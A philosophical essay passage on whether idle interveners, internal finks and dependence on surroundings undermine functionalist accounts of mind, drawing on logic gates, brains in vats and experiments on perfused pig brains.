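Several philosophers have argued this way in the debate that Pruss started from. Michael Smith holds that Jones is able to do otherwise in Frankfurt's case, and that this ability is a disposition that Black's presence only finks or masks. Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara take similar views. On their views, we find out what Jones can do by asking what he would do if he tried and Black did not interfere. If they are right, Jones could have done otherwise, so the case is not a counterexample to the principle of alternate possibilities.

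John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set Black aside in another way. They accept that Jones could not have done otherwise, but they tie his responsibility to the mechanism that actually produced his action, his own deliberation. They hold that mechanism fixed and ask whether it would have responded to good reasons for acting differently. If Black had stepped in, a different mechanism would have produced the action, so what Black would have done is irrelevant to Jones's responsibility.

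A functionalist could adopt this test and call the gate an AND gate if the mechanism that actually produces its output would, if left to run, give the right output for the other inputs. The watcher who would hold a transistor doesn't make the gate fail the test, because holding the transistor would replace that mechanism with a different one. But we need to know when one mechanism has replaced another. Fischer and Ravizza have no general rule for this and rely on there being a natural candidate in each case. If the mechanism included the watcher, its output would be 0 for every input, and the gate would fail the test.

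*Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* introduces an intervener who stands ready to *help* an agent do something if a signal comes. Such cases are meant to show that idle conditions sometimes do affect what an agent can do, which would leave us no principled reason to ignore Black. Yishai Cohen makes a similar argument against Vihvelin in *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases*, using an intervener who gives the agent an ability.

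We can treat both kinds of bystander alike with gates. The component with the missing connection is broken, no matter how much the technician beside it would help. This is harder with people. Suppose a woman's pacemaker acts only if her heart misses a beat, and so far it never has. Few of us would ignore the pacemaker when judging whether she could survive a missed beat, probably in part because it is inside her.

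In Frankfurt's own example of a willing addict, the intervener is the addiction. The addict takes his drug gladly, but if he had wanted to refrain, his addiction would have made him take it anyway. Cohen and Handfield argue in *Finking Frankfurt* (2007) that Smith's account may work for some of the classic cases but cannot explain this one, because the addiction is intrinsic to the addict.

### Interference from inside

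Koons and Pruss use the same kind of example against functionalism. They replace the bomb with a disease that would kill the woman in the same circumstances, and the manipulator with an odd disorder of the brain's auditory centre. The disordered centre monitors the rest of the brain and would push it back onto the script if it strayed. The circumstances that would trigger the disease or the correction never arise. The woman still seems to have a mind, and a functionalist who sets aside only *outside* interference cannot explain why.

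Lewis's analysis doesn't mention outside interference. It holds the basis fixed whatever threatens it, so a disorder that would remove the basis is no more of a problem for the analysis than a sorcerer who would do the same. He accepts that a thing can then have two opposite dispositions at once. A glass might have one property that would make it break when struck and another that would remove the first before the glass broke. Similarly, the woman could be disposed both to go into S′ and to stay on the script. The internal version of the argument therefore defeats this reply only if the disorder would act as a mask, or if Lewis is wrong to allow finks inside the thing that has the disposition.

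Choi and Handfield think he is wrong. Handfield alters Lewis's story so that the sorcerer enchants the glass in advance to turn itself to rubber if anyone strikes it. It is far from clear that this glass is fragile. By contrast, a triangle that Choi imagines, made of a substance that would become a rectangle if someone began to count its corners, is plainly a triangle until then. Handfield's explanation is that we judge whether a glass is fragile by its overall intrinsic state, so the enchantment counts against its being fragile, whereas we judge whether something is triangular by its geometry alone.

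He also discusses an object with a built-in jet engine that would switch on whenever anyone weighed it. He says that if the engine leaves the object's weight unchanged, as we might think, then ordinary weight is not a disposition. This reply makes his thesis hard to refute, because he can reclassify any property that seems to survive an internal fink. It is also awkward for functionalists, because if the woman's mind survives her dormant disorder, the same reasoning implies that having a mind is not a matter of the dispositions of her whole brain.

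Randolph Clarke argues that finks and masks can be internal. In one of his examples, a strong man has acquired a property that would sap his strength whenever he touched a heavy object. In another, Clarke, aged eight or nine, breaks free of the defenders in a game of American football, runs for the goal and drops the ball. Clarke holds that he was able to score, but that his tendency to drop the ball masked this ability. Choi replies that we would then have to say that a healthy bird is disposed to fall out of the sky, and that aluminium is disposed to rust, because it has the kind of microstructure that makes metals rust and only its oxide layer prevents it.

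Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, suggests how to separate the plausible cases from the absurd ones. We have to specify a disposition's circumstances as well as its trigger, since a metal rod that breaks when dropped at 10 to 20 kelvin may survive the same drop in a kitchen. Dispositions also differ in how reliably they must manifest. A boy might count as disposed to score if he would succeed in 30 per cent of attempts, and as disposed to drop the ball if he would do so in 20 per cent of runs, so he can have both dispositions. The bird would fly in nearly all the relevant circumstances, so it cannot also be disposed to fall in them. It is therefore absurd to ascribe two opposed dispositions to a thing when both are strong and share the same circumstances.

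By this rule, the woman loses her ordinary dispositions, because the disorder would return her brain to the script every time it strayed. Its disposition to stay on the script is therefore as strong as it could be. Lewis's more permissive view would let her keep her ordinary dispositions, but it has odd results for gates. An AND gate could have a built-in trip switch that would break the circuit whenever both inputs were 1. On Lewis's analysis, the gate would still be disposed to output 1 for that pair, even though an engineer who discovered the switch would discard the gate.

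A better reply for the functionalist is to describe smaller systems, as Koons and Pruss's own clauses allow. A disorder of the auditory centre is outside the visual system, so for the visual system it is an external fink, and even Handfield allows dispositions to survive those. Likewise, the trip switch is inside the casing but outside the circuit that computes AND, and Bird's rods are inside the reactor but outside the uranium. The same reply works for locked-in syndrome, which Koons and Pruss mention as an injury that can prevent nearly all behaviour. The damage blocks the route from the brain to the muscles, and a functionalist can draw the system's boundary so that the damage falls outside it.

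So we can tell internal from external interference once we have drawn a boundary, but it is hard to decide where to draw it. A healthy brain also contains mechanisms that monitor other parts and stop them. Someone who is about to swear in front of a child may stop herself, and the mechanism responsible belongs to her psychology even when it is inactive. It could be right beside the disordered tissue and just as inactive. If we exclude the disorder because it is a separate part that would interfere with the rest, we have to exclude her self-control as well. The difference seems to be that the disorder is a malfunction, but Koons and Pruss argue that no theory could list all the possible malfunctions, since there is no limit to how complex an injury or illness might be.

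### Dispositions that depend on the surroundings

Lewis's argument from duplicates also assumes that the relevant dispositions are intrinsic. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some are not. A key loses its power to open a certain door when a locksmith changes the lock, though the key stays the same. Handfield discusses two more of her examples, vulnerability and a property close to weight. She defines the second as a disposition to make a properly built scale give a certain reading in the gravitational field the object is in. A duplicate on the moon would lack that disposition.

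If being an AND gate were like being vulnerable, the watcher would remove it, as a good bodyguard removes someone's vulnerability. Handfield finds that every candidate fink for vulnerability he can think of removes the vulnerability itself. So a functionalist can't assume that a role survives an idle intervener just because the role is a disposition, and has to show that it resembles fragility in this respect.

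She might instead accept that some roles are extrinsic but deny that the gate's function depends on the watcher. Even an extrinsic disposition depends on only some of a thing's surroundings. Handfield imagines a child who follows an object and would meddle with the scale whenever anyone tried to weigh it. The child doesn't affect the object's weight, though a change in the gravitational field would. By analogy, the gate's function could depend on its power supply and not on the watcher. But we know that weight depends on the field because McKitrick's definition mentions it. The AND gate's table mentions neither the power supply nor the watcher, so it gives no basis for treating them differently.

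Lewis's analysis faces the same difficulty with the gate in the drawer. His principle implies that the gate has the same dispositions as its working duplicate, but without power the gate would output nothing even if it kept its wiring. Lewis could add power to the trigger, as he does with the absence of an antidote, but then the description of what the gate does by itself would include one of its support conditions.

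## Isolating the system: the body without air, food and water

The gate in the drawer suggests a simpler way to exclude the watcher. A functionalist could ask how a system would work if there were nothing around it. Nobody could then interfere, and whatever the system did would be due to the system alone. Pruss briefly considers this proposal and rejects it because the human body soon dies without air, food and water.

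His reply is an argument by analogy from bodies to minds, and its steps are roughly these.

1. On the isolation proposal, a system's functional description states how the system would work apart from its environment.
2. Apart from its environment, a human body would have no air, food or water, and it would soon die.
3. So the proposal describes a healthy human body as something that soon stops working.
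4. That is a bad description of how a healthy body works.
5. Systems with minds depend on their surroundings in the same way, so the proposal describes them badly too.

Step 5 needs little defence for humans, since a human mind depends on a living brain. It is less obvious for other possible minds, since we can imagine one that needs nothing from outside. But the isolation proposal has to hold for every system with a mind, so it fails if it doesn't hold for human beings, the systems we are surest have minds.

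Complete isolation would also remove the inputs. An isolated AND gate receives none, so its behaviour doesn't fill in any row of its truth table. The proposal therefore has to allow inputs and distinguish them from everything else that crosses the boundary. This is easy for a gate, because engineers have labelled its input lines, but harder for an animal, because the same breath carries both oxygen and odours.

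Empty space is also an environment, and it affects the body. In a vacuum, nothing presses on the skin, and the body radiates heat and gets almost none back. Someone who asks how a body would work with nothing around it has therefore chosen a vacuum as its environment, which is a strange choice for an animal.

### What to take away

A functionalist can exclude the observer without removing the rest of the system's environment. The table compares total isolation with two selective procedures, using a gate on a workbench as the example.

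| What we take away | Watcher | Power supply | Workbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything outside the gate | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Only things that would interfere | Gone | Stays | Stays |
| Everything except inputs and supplies | Gone | Stays | Gone |

Pruss's analogy counts only against total isolation. A body dies without air, but neither selective procedure removes the air. An engineer who tests a gate with a regulated power supply and a biologist who keeps a slice of brain tissue alive in a dish both follow the procedure in the bottom row. A whole brain kept alive in a vat would be a larger example.

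The two selective procedures usually agree, because things like the workbench make no difference. They give different results when the same thing both supplies the system and would interfere with it. Suppose the gate's inputs are never both 1, but its power supply contains a trip that would cut the power if they were. If we remove whatever would interfere, we remove the power supply, and the gate outputs nothing. If we keep whatever supplies the gate, we keep the trip, and the gate would not output 1 for two 1s. To get the AND gate's table, we have to keep the power and leave out the trip, which means imagining a power supply that works as it should. The same problem would arise for a hospital patient whose ventilator had a similar fault.

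Physicists often isolate systems selectively, by quantity. Cuffaro and Hartmann, in *The Open Systems View* (2021), define a closed system as one that exchanges no energy, matter, heat, information or anything else with its environment. They add that a system may be closed with respect to just one of these. A sealed flask, for instance, keeps matter in but lets heat through. A functionalist can't separate supplies from interference by quantity, because both may involve the same one. The power supply delivers charge to the gate, and so would a watcher who connected the gate's output wire to a battery. The functionalist therefore needs another rule for deciding which supplies to keep.

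### The first few seconds

Total isolation can be defended without such a rule. Pruss says the body dies "pretty quickly", but many of the changes a functional description covers happen much faster. If a system would respond to an input before the loss of its supplies had any effect, we could describe the response without mentioning the supplies. A reader made a similar suggestion about Shiller's bomb.

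Neurons typically respond to their inputs within milliseconds, but a brain takes far longer to fail when its blood supply is cut off. In 1943, Rossen, Kabat and Anderson published experiments in which they stopped the flow of blood to people's brains. *Experimental Arrest of Cerebral Blood Flow in Human Subjects* (2011) traces the work to wartime pilots who lost consciousness during rapid ascents. The investigators suspected that poor blood flow to the brain was the cause, and they built an inflatable neck cuff with which they stopped the flow for up to 100 seconds.

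The subjects were schizophrenic patients and prison inmates. Charpier (2023) calls the study unethical in *Between life and death*, a review of research on dying brains. Within five to seven seconds, the subjects' eyes became fixed and their field of vision narrowed. About a second later, their heads dropped and they slumped in their chairs.

Later work on animals gives similar times. The review *Electrophysiologic evidence of loss of consciousness in cattle during slaughter* finds that in the better studies cattle lose consciousness about 4 to 13 seconds after a cut to the neck. It attributes the much longer times reported in some studies to their methods. *Decapitation in Rats* concludes that rats probably lose consciousness within seconds, although their neurons take nearly a minute to lose the voltage across their membranes.

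So there is a window of several seconds. If a neuron takes five milliseconds to respond, six seconds allows 1,200 responses in a row. A person can recognise a face or wince at a pinprick in much less time. During the window, the brain runs on what it already contains, including the oxygen in its tissue and the differences in ion concentration that a neuron uses when it fires. An exact duplicate would contain the same things, so they are intrinsic to the brain.

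How long a system keeps working in isolation depends on where we draw its boundary. The brain has no store of nutrients, according to *Clinical pathophysiology of hypoxic ischemic brain injury after cardiac arrest*, and is in a metabolic crisis within minutes of the heart stopping. The whole body has more in reserve, and most people can still think while holding their breath for half a minute.

The reply works worse for logic gates, even though they switch in nanoseconds or less. A typical gate draws charge from its power supply to raise its output to 1, and it stores almost none itself. If the supply vanished, the gate would fail in about the time it takes to respond. A short interval helps only when a system's reserves last longer than its responses take, and a very fast system may have very small reserves.

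### What a short interval leaves out

The cuff experiments removed only one of the brain's supplies. The subjects still had air pressing on them and a warm room. Shiller mentions pressure as an outside force that a conscious brain needs, and losing it would affect the brain much faster than losing oxygen. If the air around a head vanished, the drop in pressure would travel through the tissue at about the speed of sound in water, roughly 1,500 metres per second, and cross the head in about a tenth of a millisecond, before most neurons could respond. We could choose an even shorter interval, but then no neuron would have time to respond.

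Temperature is less of a problem for something as large as a brain. The speed of its chemical reactions depends on the temperature of the tissue itself, and a head cools slowly. The temperature of a tiny exposed component, such as a transistor, can follow that of its surroundings much more closely, so outside temperature also affects some systems almost at once.

Learning and planning raise a different difficulty, because they take too long to happen in isolation. Learning a language takes months, and the learner has to eat and sleep during that time. A functionalist could answer that long processes consist of short ones, so we can describe each step in isolation and then put the steps together.

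Let F be the change an isolated brain would undergo in a hundredth of a second, ignoring inputs for simplicity. A brain in state *x* would then go to F(*x*), then to F(F(*x*)), and so on. But after 600 steps, the brain has been isolated for six seconds and is unconscious or nearly so. To describe what ordinarily happens, we have to restore the oxygen and sugar that the brain uses up at each step. If R is the change that restores them, an ordinary brain goes from *x* to R(F(*x*)), then to R(F(R(F(*x*)))), and so on. R describes what the surroundings do, so a functionalist has to justify including the oxygen, much as she had to justify leaving out the explosion when she added up rates of change in the case of Shiller's bomb.

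She could reply that a machine table lists only single steps, not how many the machine will take. A brain with enough oxygen in its tissue now will take the next step whether or not more is coming. On this view, a brain's functional organisation at a given moment consists of its possible next steps. Apart from the problem of pressure, this is a reasonable position. It makes functional organisation intrinsic, and no outside watcher can change it. But the roles functionalists usually discuss take much longer than one step. Pain tends to produce a desire to be rid of it, and somebody who expects rain tends to take an umbrella. These tendencies follow from the single steps only if something like R keeps the brain supplied.

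A longer window would cover more of these roles, but somebody would have to decide when it ends. An isolated brain behaves abnormally before it stops. In rats deprived of oxygen, Charpier reports, fast electrical activity surges through the cortex after 10 to 35 seconds, and the cortex falls silent after about 30 to 60. We don't want to count that surge as something a healthy rat's brain is organised to do. The natural way to exclude it is to end the window before anything goes wrong, but this relies on an idea of normal working, which isolation was supposed to make unnecessary.

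Isolation also leaves everything inside the boundary in place, including the disordered auditory centre that Koons and Pruss describe. If a functionalist excludes the disorder by describing only the visual system, the rest of the brain becomes part of the environment, and total isolation cuts off the blood and signals that the visual system gets from outside.

### Flames, rocks and dormant animals

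The human body belongs to a large class of systems that depend on their surroundings like this. Bickhard, in *Function, Anticipation, Representation*, describes these systems as far from thermodynamic equilibrium. A system is at equilibrium when nothing flows through it any longer and its internal differences of temperature and concentration have evened out. A far-from-equilibrium system runs down to that state unless exchanges with its environment prevent it.

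One of Bickhard's examples is a chemical bath in which reactions continue only because electric pumps bring in fresh chemicals. The bath does nothing to keep the pumps running, whereas a candle flame helps keep itself burning. Its heat keeps the temperature high enough for burning, and the hot air rises, which draws in fresh oxygen and carries away waste. But the flame also needs wax, the right kind of air, and gravity, without which the hot air would not rise. Bickhard calls the conditions such a process relies on its "dynamic presuppositions". They are close to support conditions, and he treats them as part of any account of how the process works.

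Atoms don't need such exchanges. In *Process Metaphysics* (2024), Bickhard calls atoms energy wells. An atom stays as it is in isolation and breaks up only if something hits it with enough energy. Campbell draws the same contrast in *A Process-Based Model for an Interactive Ontology*, arguing that far-from-equilibrium systems are necessarily open and that we cannot say what an organism is without mentioning its interactions with its environment.

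If this is right, applying the isolation proposal to a flame or an animal means working out how it would behave in conditions where it would soon stop existing. This generalises Pruss's example, but it doesn't imply that a flame has no intrinsic properties. At any instant a flame has a shape, a temperature and a chemical composition, which a duplicate would share. But these properties don't determine what the flame will do beyond the next moment.

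Even a system that survives isolation may not work while isolated, as the following examples show.

| Taken out of its surroundings | Does it survive? | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|
| A wound-up mechanical watch | Yes | Until the spring runs down |
| A computer without power | Yes | No |
| A dried tardigrade | Often for years | Not while it is dry |
| A candle flame | No | No |

Some writers would not expect to find an animal in the third row. In *ch 12 extract 3*, a chapter extract he posted online, McGilchrist argues that organisms, unlike machines, cannot be switched off without being destroyed. He describes an organism as an unceasing flow of matter and energy, and says it would die immediately if the flow stopped even for an instant. He quotes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who compared an animal to a flame in this respect. McGilchrist draws here on the philosopher of biology Daniel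 Nicholson, who holds that machines exist independently of what they do.

McGilchrist's claim is generally correct but too strong. As Leonardo Bich explains, organisms have to take in energy and materials to build and repair themselves, and they die and decay when they stop. But some organisms can stop and start again. Tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, can dry out, spend years with no detectable metabolism, and revive in water. Some have survived the vacuum of space. Many seeds and bacterial spores can also stay dormant for years. In Bickhard's terms, drying seems to turn a tardigrade from something like a flame into something more like an energy well.

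Tardigrades therefore count against the claim that isolation always kills, but they don't support the isolation proposal. A dried tardigrade in a vacuum responds to almost nothing, and the same is true of a computer without power. An AND gate and an OR gate behave identically without power, so describing how they behave in isolation would not distinguish them. We distinguish them by what they would do with power, just as we say that a dried tardigrade can walk because it would walk if put in water.

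A large dose of a barbiturate can stop all spontaneous activity in a rat's cortex, but the neurons still fire when an experimenter injects current into them. When a lack of oxygen silences the cortex, according to Charpier, the neurons also lose the ability to fire after a minute or two. This loss may be reversible. In rats that got oxygen back two to four minutes after the supply stopped, neurons recovered in about 60 per cent of cases.

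If functional organisation requires being able to respond now, the drugged cortex keeps at least some of it, while the cortex without oxygen loses it. We could instead say that a brain keeps its functional organisation as long as it *would* respond once it had oxygen again, in which case many of the silent rat brains kept theirs too. The second answer fits how we talk about dormant animals and switched-off computers, but it means that a description of the brain's function must again include supplies from outside, such as oxygen.

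### Putting the supplies inside the boundary

If a system's supplies are outside it, we can move the boundary to include them. An engineer does this by building a battery into a gate's casing. We could also treat a diver and her air tank as one system, which would keep working without outside air until the tank ran out.

Each larger system needs something from further out. The tank runs empty, and a sealed room full of air gradually fills with carbon dioxide. Plants could renew the air, but they need sunlight. Campbell points out that even the Earth is a far-from-equilibrium system that depends on energy from the sun and on radiating heat into space. Cuffaro and Hartmann say that physics gives us reasons to believe the cosmos is the only truly closed system. They suggest that anyone who treats closed systems as fundamental would have to agree with the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer that the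 cosmos is the one fundamental thing.

This regress threatens functionalism less than it seems to, because functionalists don't have to show that a mind could last for ever in isolation. A capsule stocked with a day's air, food and water would let us describe a day of somebody's thinking, and a larger one might be enough for a lifetime, so we can stop enlarging the system long before it includes the whole universe.

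If we draw the boundary around the room to include the air, we also include the watcher and the bomb, so removing everything outside the system leaves them in place. If we extended the boundary to the whole cosmos, it would include every idle intervener. We could try to include the air but exclude the watcher, but then we would need the same rule for identifying supplies that selective isolation needed.

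If a woman in a stocked capsule is in pain, the pain belongs to her, not to the capsule as a whole. If two people are in the capsule, there are two minds but only one enlarged system. To describe either mind, a functionalist would have to pick out that person and say how their states interact with the rest of the capsule, which would then be their environment again.

Physicists can describe an open system without isolating it or treating it as part of a larger closed system. *Quantum Systems Other Than the Universe* (2024) compares its own view with Cuffaro and Hartmann's. According to the paper, the two seem compatible, but the open systems that Cuffaro and Hartmann discuss have to be autonomous. Roughly, a system is autonomous if we can state laws for how it changes without also tracking the state of everything around it. Once we recognise that these systems must be autonomous, the paper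 argues, it matters much less that nothing except perhaps the cosmos is perfectly isolated. Cuffaro and Hartmann observe that sciences outside physics do not generally have to derive the behaviour of an open system from that of a larger closed one.

A cup of coffee at temperature *T* in a room at temperature *T*₀ cools at a rate of about *k*(*T* − *T*₀), where *k* is a constant that depends on the cup and the air around it. We can use this equation without putting the coffee in a vacuum or treating the room as part of the coffee. A functionalist could describe a brain in the same way, with a steady blood supply in place of the room's steady temperature. The cooling coffee is a much better model of a functional description than a totally isolated system is.

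But the equation holds only in the right surroundings. Suppose the coffee's owner drinks it at 50 degrees, but someone would have put the cup on a stove if the coffee had fallen below 40. The equation correctly describes how the coffee actually cools, but it is wrong about what would have happened if she had left it on the table for another hour. The room's temperature appears in the equation as *T*₀, and a description of a brain could similarly include blood flow, oxygen and pressure, but no such quantity represents whether someone is waiting to interfere.

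## Brains separated from their bodies

One way to isolate a system is to keep its inputs and supplies and remove everything else. Philosophers have long imagined doing this to a person by putting her brain in a vat of nutrients and having a computer send its nerves the signals they would have received from her body. They usually use this case to ask how we could know that we aren't brains in vats, but it also matters for functionalism, because if a brain would work normally in a vat, we could describe its function without mentioning the rest of the body or the world, provided we could say what the vat has to supply.

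In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) ask what it would take to make a brain in a vat work exactly as it did in its body. They follow Daniel Dennett in treating this as an engineering problem, and conclude that the vat would have to be another body.

### What the vat would have to do

A brain in a vat would first have to be kept alive. It would need a fluid to float in, a supply of blood or some substitute, a pump, and equipment to replace the oxygen, glucose and other substances it uses. The blood flow to each part of the brain would have to change with that part's activity, because more active parts need more blood. Other organs also respond to the brain's activity. *Embodiment or Envatment?* (Cosmelli and Thompson, 2010) describes how the brain raises the level of glucose in the blood by making the adrenal glands release cortisol and adrenaline. The cortisol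 then acts on the brain, which adjusts the glands' output in response. A vat would need a substitute for these glands.

The second task is to couple the apparatus to the brain's own activity. Much of that activity arises spontaneously, so nobody could set the pump in advance to meet the brain's needs. The brain and the apparatus have to regulate each other. Thompson and Cosmelli say that we find the necessary robustness and flexibility only in systems that maintain and regulate themselves, namely organisms.

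Thompson and Cosmelli use this point to defend a remark by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who suspected that a brain in a vat might have some mind but doubted that anyone could give it fully realistic signals from a body. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro found this confused. He asked what would make the mind abnormal if the signals were exactly right. They answer that identical inputs do not guarantee identical states. Small differences between two brains can grow quickly, and most of the signals a brain receives from its body result from what the brain has just done. Signals recorded from one brain would therefore soon be wrong for another.

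This explains why a recording could not replace a body. It is not an objection to machine tables, because they give a response for each *combination* of state and input. Two brains whose states differ slightly could respond differently to the same signal and still both satisfy the same very large table. Random noise might make even exact duplicates respond differently, but a table can list the probability of each response.

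The third task is to reproduce normal stimulation. A device attached to the optic nerve would have to stimulate every fibre in the right pattern, and change the pattern whenever the brain tried to move its eyes. Nobody could prepare all the patterns beforehand, because even a choice of ten movements at each of twenty steps would give 10²⁰ possible sequences. Dennett argues that even the fastest computer could not do the necessary calculations. The stimulation would also disturb the brain's chemistry, so the stimulators would have to work together with the life support. Thompson and Cosmelli infer that the best and probably the only solution is to give the brain real, though synthetic, sense organs and limbs that it can control.

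A vat with all these features would be what they call a surrogate body. It need not be made of flesh, but its functional organisation would have to be enough like that of a living body. It would sustain itself and control its own contact with the outside world. They offer this as a null hypothesis that anyone who thinks the brain alone is enough for consciousness would have to refute.

The argument is weakest at the third stage. A simulated body and world could also respond to the brain's commands, and the simulation would have to calculate only the scenes that result from the movements the brain actually commands. If no computer is fast enough, that is a problem for anyone who wants to build the vat, but functionalism is a theory about all possible minds. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that bare conceivability tells us almost nothing about how neuroscience should explain consciousness. That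 reply is reasonable in a dispute about research programmes, but it doesn't help them against a functionalist who needs only a possible case. The third stage does establish that the stimulation would have to respond to the brain.

The first two stages are harder for a functionalist. A physicist can describe cooling coffee by assuming a steady room temperature, but she can't describe the brain by assuming a steady blood supply, because a normal supply depends on what the brain does. For example, more blood would arrive if the visual cortex became more active. Suppose that the vat's pump would stall if activity in the visual cortex rose above a certain level, which it never does. The brain would then not respond normally to an unusually bright scene. Like the trip in the gate's power supply, this fault is never triggered, and the functionalist again needs a standard of proper working to exclude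 it.

She could count the surrogate body as part of the system, but a whole body still needs air, food and water.

### Cause and constitution

Block would deny that the surrogate body is part of the system that has the experience. The philosopher Alva Noë holds that perceiving partly consists in exercising bodily skills, so a creature must have a body like ours to perceive as we do. In a 2005 review, Block replied that Noë had confused what causes an experience with what constitutes it. On his view, moving one's eyes helps to put the brain into a certain state, and the experience depends directly on that state. If the same brain state came about in some other way, the person would have the same experience. Block applies this even to a brain that forms by chance from particles in empty space.

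Sydney Shoemaker and Robert Wilson developed distinctions that allow a fuller statement of the view. Suppose that the firing of certain nerve fibres plays the role of pain. A fibre firing in a dish is not a pain, because nothing there would wince or want relief. The firing is the *core realisation* of pain, the part that most directly plays the role. The *total realisation* also includes the rest of the system that the fibres must belong to for their firing to play that role. The total realisation is enough for pain only under certain *background conditions*, which normally include a working heart and air to breathe. For the AND gate, the rest of the circuit belongs to the total realisation and the power supply to the background conditions.

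Block adapts this for neuroscience. His "core neural correlate" of a conscious state is the brain activity that distinguishes that state from others, for example seeing red from seeing green. The rest of the total neural correlate consists of enabling conditions, without which the person would not be conscious of anything.

In "Two Views of Realization" (2001), Wilson argued that realisation depends on context. Philosophers often assume that whatever realises a thing's property lies within the thing and is enough to guarantee the property, but Wilson argued that these two assumptions conflict. For example, a banknote's paper and ink are inside the note, but they don't guarantee that it is money, since a perfect forgery has identical paper and ink and isn't money. Whatever does guarantee it includes the bank that issued the note. If mental states are like this, no description of a brain alone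 will be enough to establish which ones it has. Wilson's argument shows that we can't simply assume otherwise, but it doesn't establish which mental states are like banknotes in this respect, though beliefs about money seem likelier candidates than headaches.

These distinctions make it easier to state the view that only the brain matters, which is that the total neural realisation is enough for consciousness, given appropriate background conditions. But the word "appropriate" raises the question Pruss asked about environments. The pump that would stall provides all the blood the brain actually needs, and we can't tell from the definition of a background condition whether that pump is an appropriate one.

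Cosmelli and Thompson also doubt that anyone knows how to distinguish what constitutes consciousness from what merely causes it. We usually identify the core realisation as the most salient cause, and what is salient depends on what we want to explain. The oxygen supply, for example, is salient to someone studying altitude sickness but not to someone studying colour vision. They add that in a system like the brain, where everything affects everything else, there may be no core realisation smaller than the whole system.

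They then suggest testing whether the brain processes crucial for consciousness could occur without the body. If they could not, that would be a reason to think that the body helps constitute consciousness. But two things can depend closely on each other without one being part of what the other does. When a computer's processor works harder, it draws more current, and its voltage regulator has to respond almost immediately. Neither can do its job without the other, yet an engineer can explain how the processor adds two numbers without mentioning the regulator, except to assume that it works.

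Thompson and Cosmelli concede much of this in their 2011 paper. They draw on Susan Hurley, who asked whether we can "unplug" internal factors from one set of surroundings and plug them into another without changing them. If we can't, we can never hold a person's brain constant while we vary the body. Hurley observed that the person's experience might still depend on the brain alone, in the sense that it could not differ unless the brain did. Thompson and Cosmelli accept this, and conclude only that we can't *explain* consciousness by studying the brain apart from the body. So entanglement doesn't refute Block's claim about constitution, but it does mean he can't rely on the thought experiment that makes the claim so appealing.

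A functionalist can ask whether a bodily process appears in a mental state's role or only supports the system that has the state. If fear makes the heart race, and feeling it race makes the fear worse, the racing heart is part of how fear works. Pumping blood to the brain is only a support condition. Since the same heart does both, we can't simply sort whole organs into one group or the other, and it is hard to settle the dispute by asking whether "the body" is part of the system.

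The philosopher Jesse Prinz thinks the evidence favours the brain as the basis of consciousness. Nobody has found cells outside it that vary with experience in both content and timing, and people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that such evidence concerns how a conscious person's experiences differ, not why she is conscious at all. Being conscious seems to depend on structures deep in the brain that also regulate the body. Their point about Prinz's evidence is fair, but these structures are still parts of the brain. The reply works only if we can't separate what the structures do for consciousness from what they do for the body.

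Andy Clark makes a different case for the brain. If experience requires neurons to coordinate within milliseconds, the body may be too slow to do more than influence the process from outside. This resembles the suggestion that we could describe an isolated brain over a very short interval. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that light passes through the eye much faster than neurons build up coordinated activity, so the body is not always slower. They add that fast brain processes might be necessary for experience but not sufficient.

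They compare experience to digestion. A disembodied stomach that went through the same internal states as a working one would not be digesting anything, and in their view a disembodied brain would not be experiencing anything either. But we already know that digestion requires food, whereas they and Block disagree about whether experience similarly requires something outside the brain.

A functionalist can't simply side with Block, who is not a functionalist about conscious experience. Block can say that the brain in empty space has an experience because of the state it is in, but a functionalist has to ask what that state would lead to. In empty space, it would lead almost immediately to the brain's destruction. If the functionalist says that the brain would have winced and asked for help in a suitable body, she has to specify that body and its surroundings.

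### Pig brains perfused after death

Researchers have kept large brains partly working outside the body, though nobody has built Dennett's vat. *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem* (Vrselja, Daniele et al., 2019) describes experiments on 32 brains from pigs slaughtered at a food-processing plant. Four hours after death, the researchers connected brains through their arteries to a machine that pumped an oxygen-carrying fluid through them in pulses for six hours. The machine also filtered the fluid, controlled its gases and gradually warmed the brains to 37°C. For comparison, the researchers pumped a simpler fluid through some brains, left others without fluid for the ten hours after death, and examined others about an hour after death.

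Much of the tissue's small-scale function returned. Fluid reached the smallest vessels, and the arteries widened in response to a drug. The brains took up oxygen at about the rate of a living pig's brain, and immune cells reacted when the researchers injected a bacterial toxin. After six hours, the researchers cut slices from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and injected current into single neurons. Every neuron they recorded fired repeatedly, and some signals passed between neurons spontaneously. In the brains that received the simpler fluid, the flow had stopped by the end of the six hours, and the tissue had swollen and broken down.

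But the electrodes on the surface of the perfused brains never detected organised electrical activity. One possible reason is that the fluid contained drugs that block neuronal activity. Four hours without oxygen may also have damaged the connections that such activity requires, or the brains may have needed more than six hours to recover. Earlier studies of living animals found that the longer the blood supply had stopped, the longer electrical activity took to return. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* calls the pig brains post-mortem brains in vats, but notes that the evidence of signalling comes from a small number of neurons in a dish.

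The drugs may have masked the brain's disposition to produce organised activity, preventing the activity without removing the disposition, or the brain may have lost the disposition altogether. Washing the drugs out of the whole brain would help to decide, but the researchers washed them out only from slices 0.3 millimetres thick, which no longer contain the whole network. The experiment therefore shows that individual neurons can keep their responses when the whole brain shows no sign of working together. Somebody who described only the neurons would conclude that much of the functional organisation survived, but the experiment does not show whether it survived in the brain as a whole.

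The experiment also included a real idle intervener. The researchers didn't want to risk creating a conscious brain that might suffer, so they planned to give anaesthetic or cool the brain if organised activity appeared. None did, so they never intervened. Suppose that such activity, once begun, would have spread and continued if the researchers had not been ready to stop it. Anyone assessing what the brain had recovered would still disregard the unused anaesthetic, though they would have to account for the drugs that were actually in the fluid. This supports the ordinary judgement behind Pruss's argument, that an intervener who never acts doesn't change what a system is like. It also shows that physiologists need a way to set idle interveners aside, whatever philosophers say about minds.

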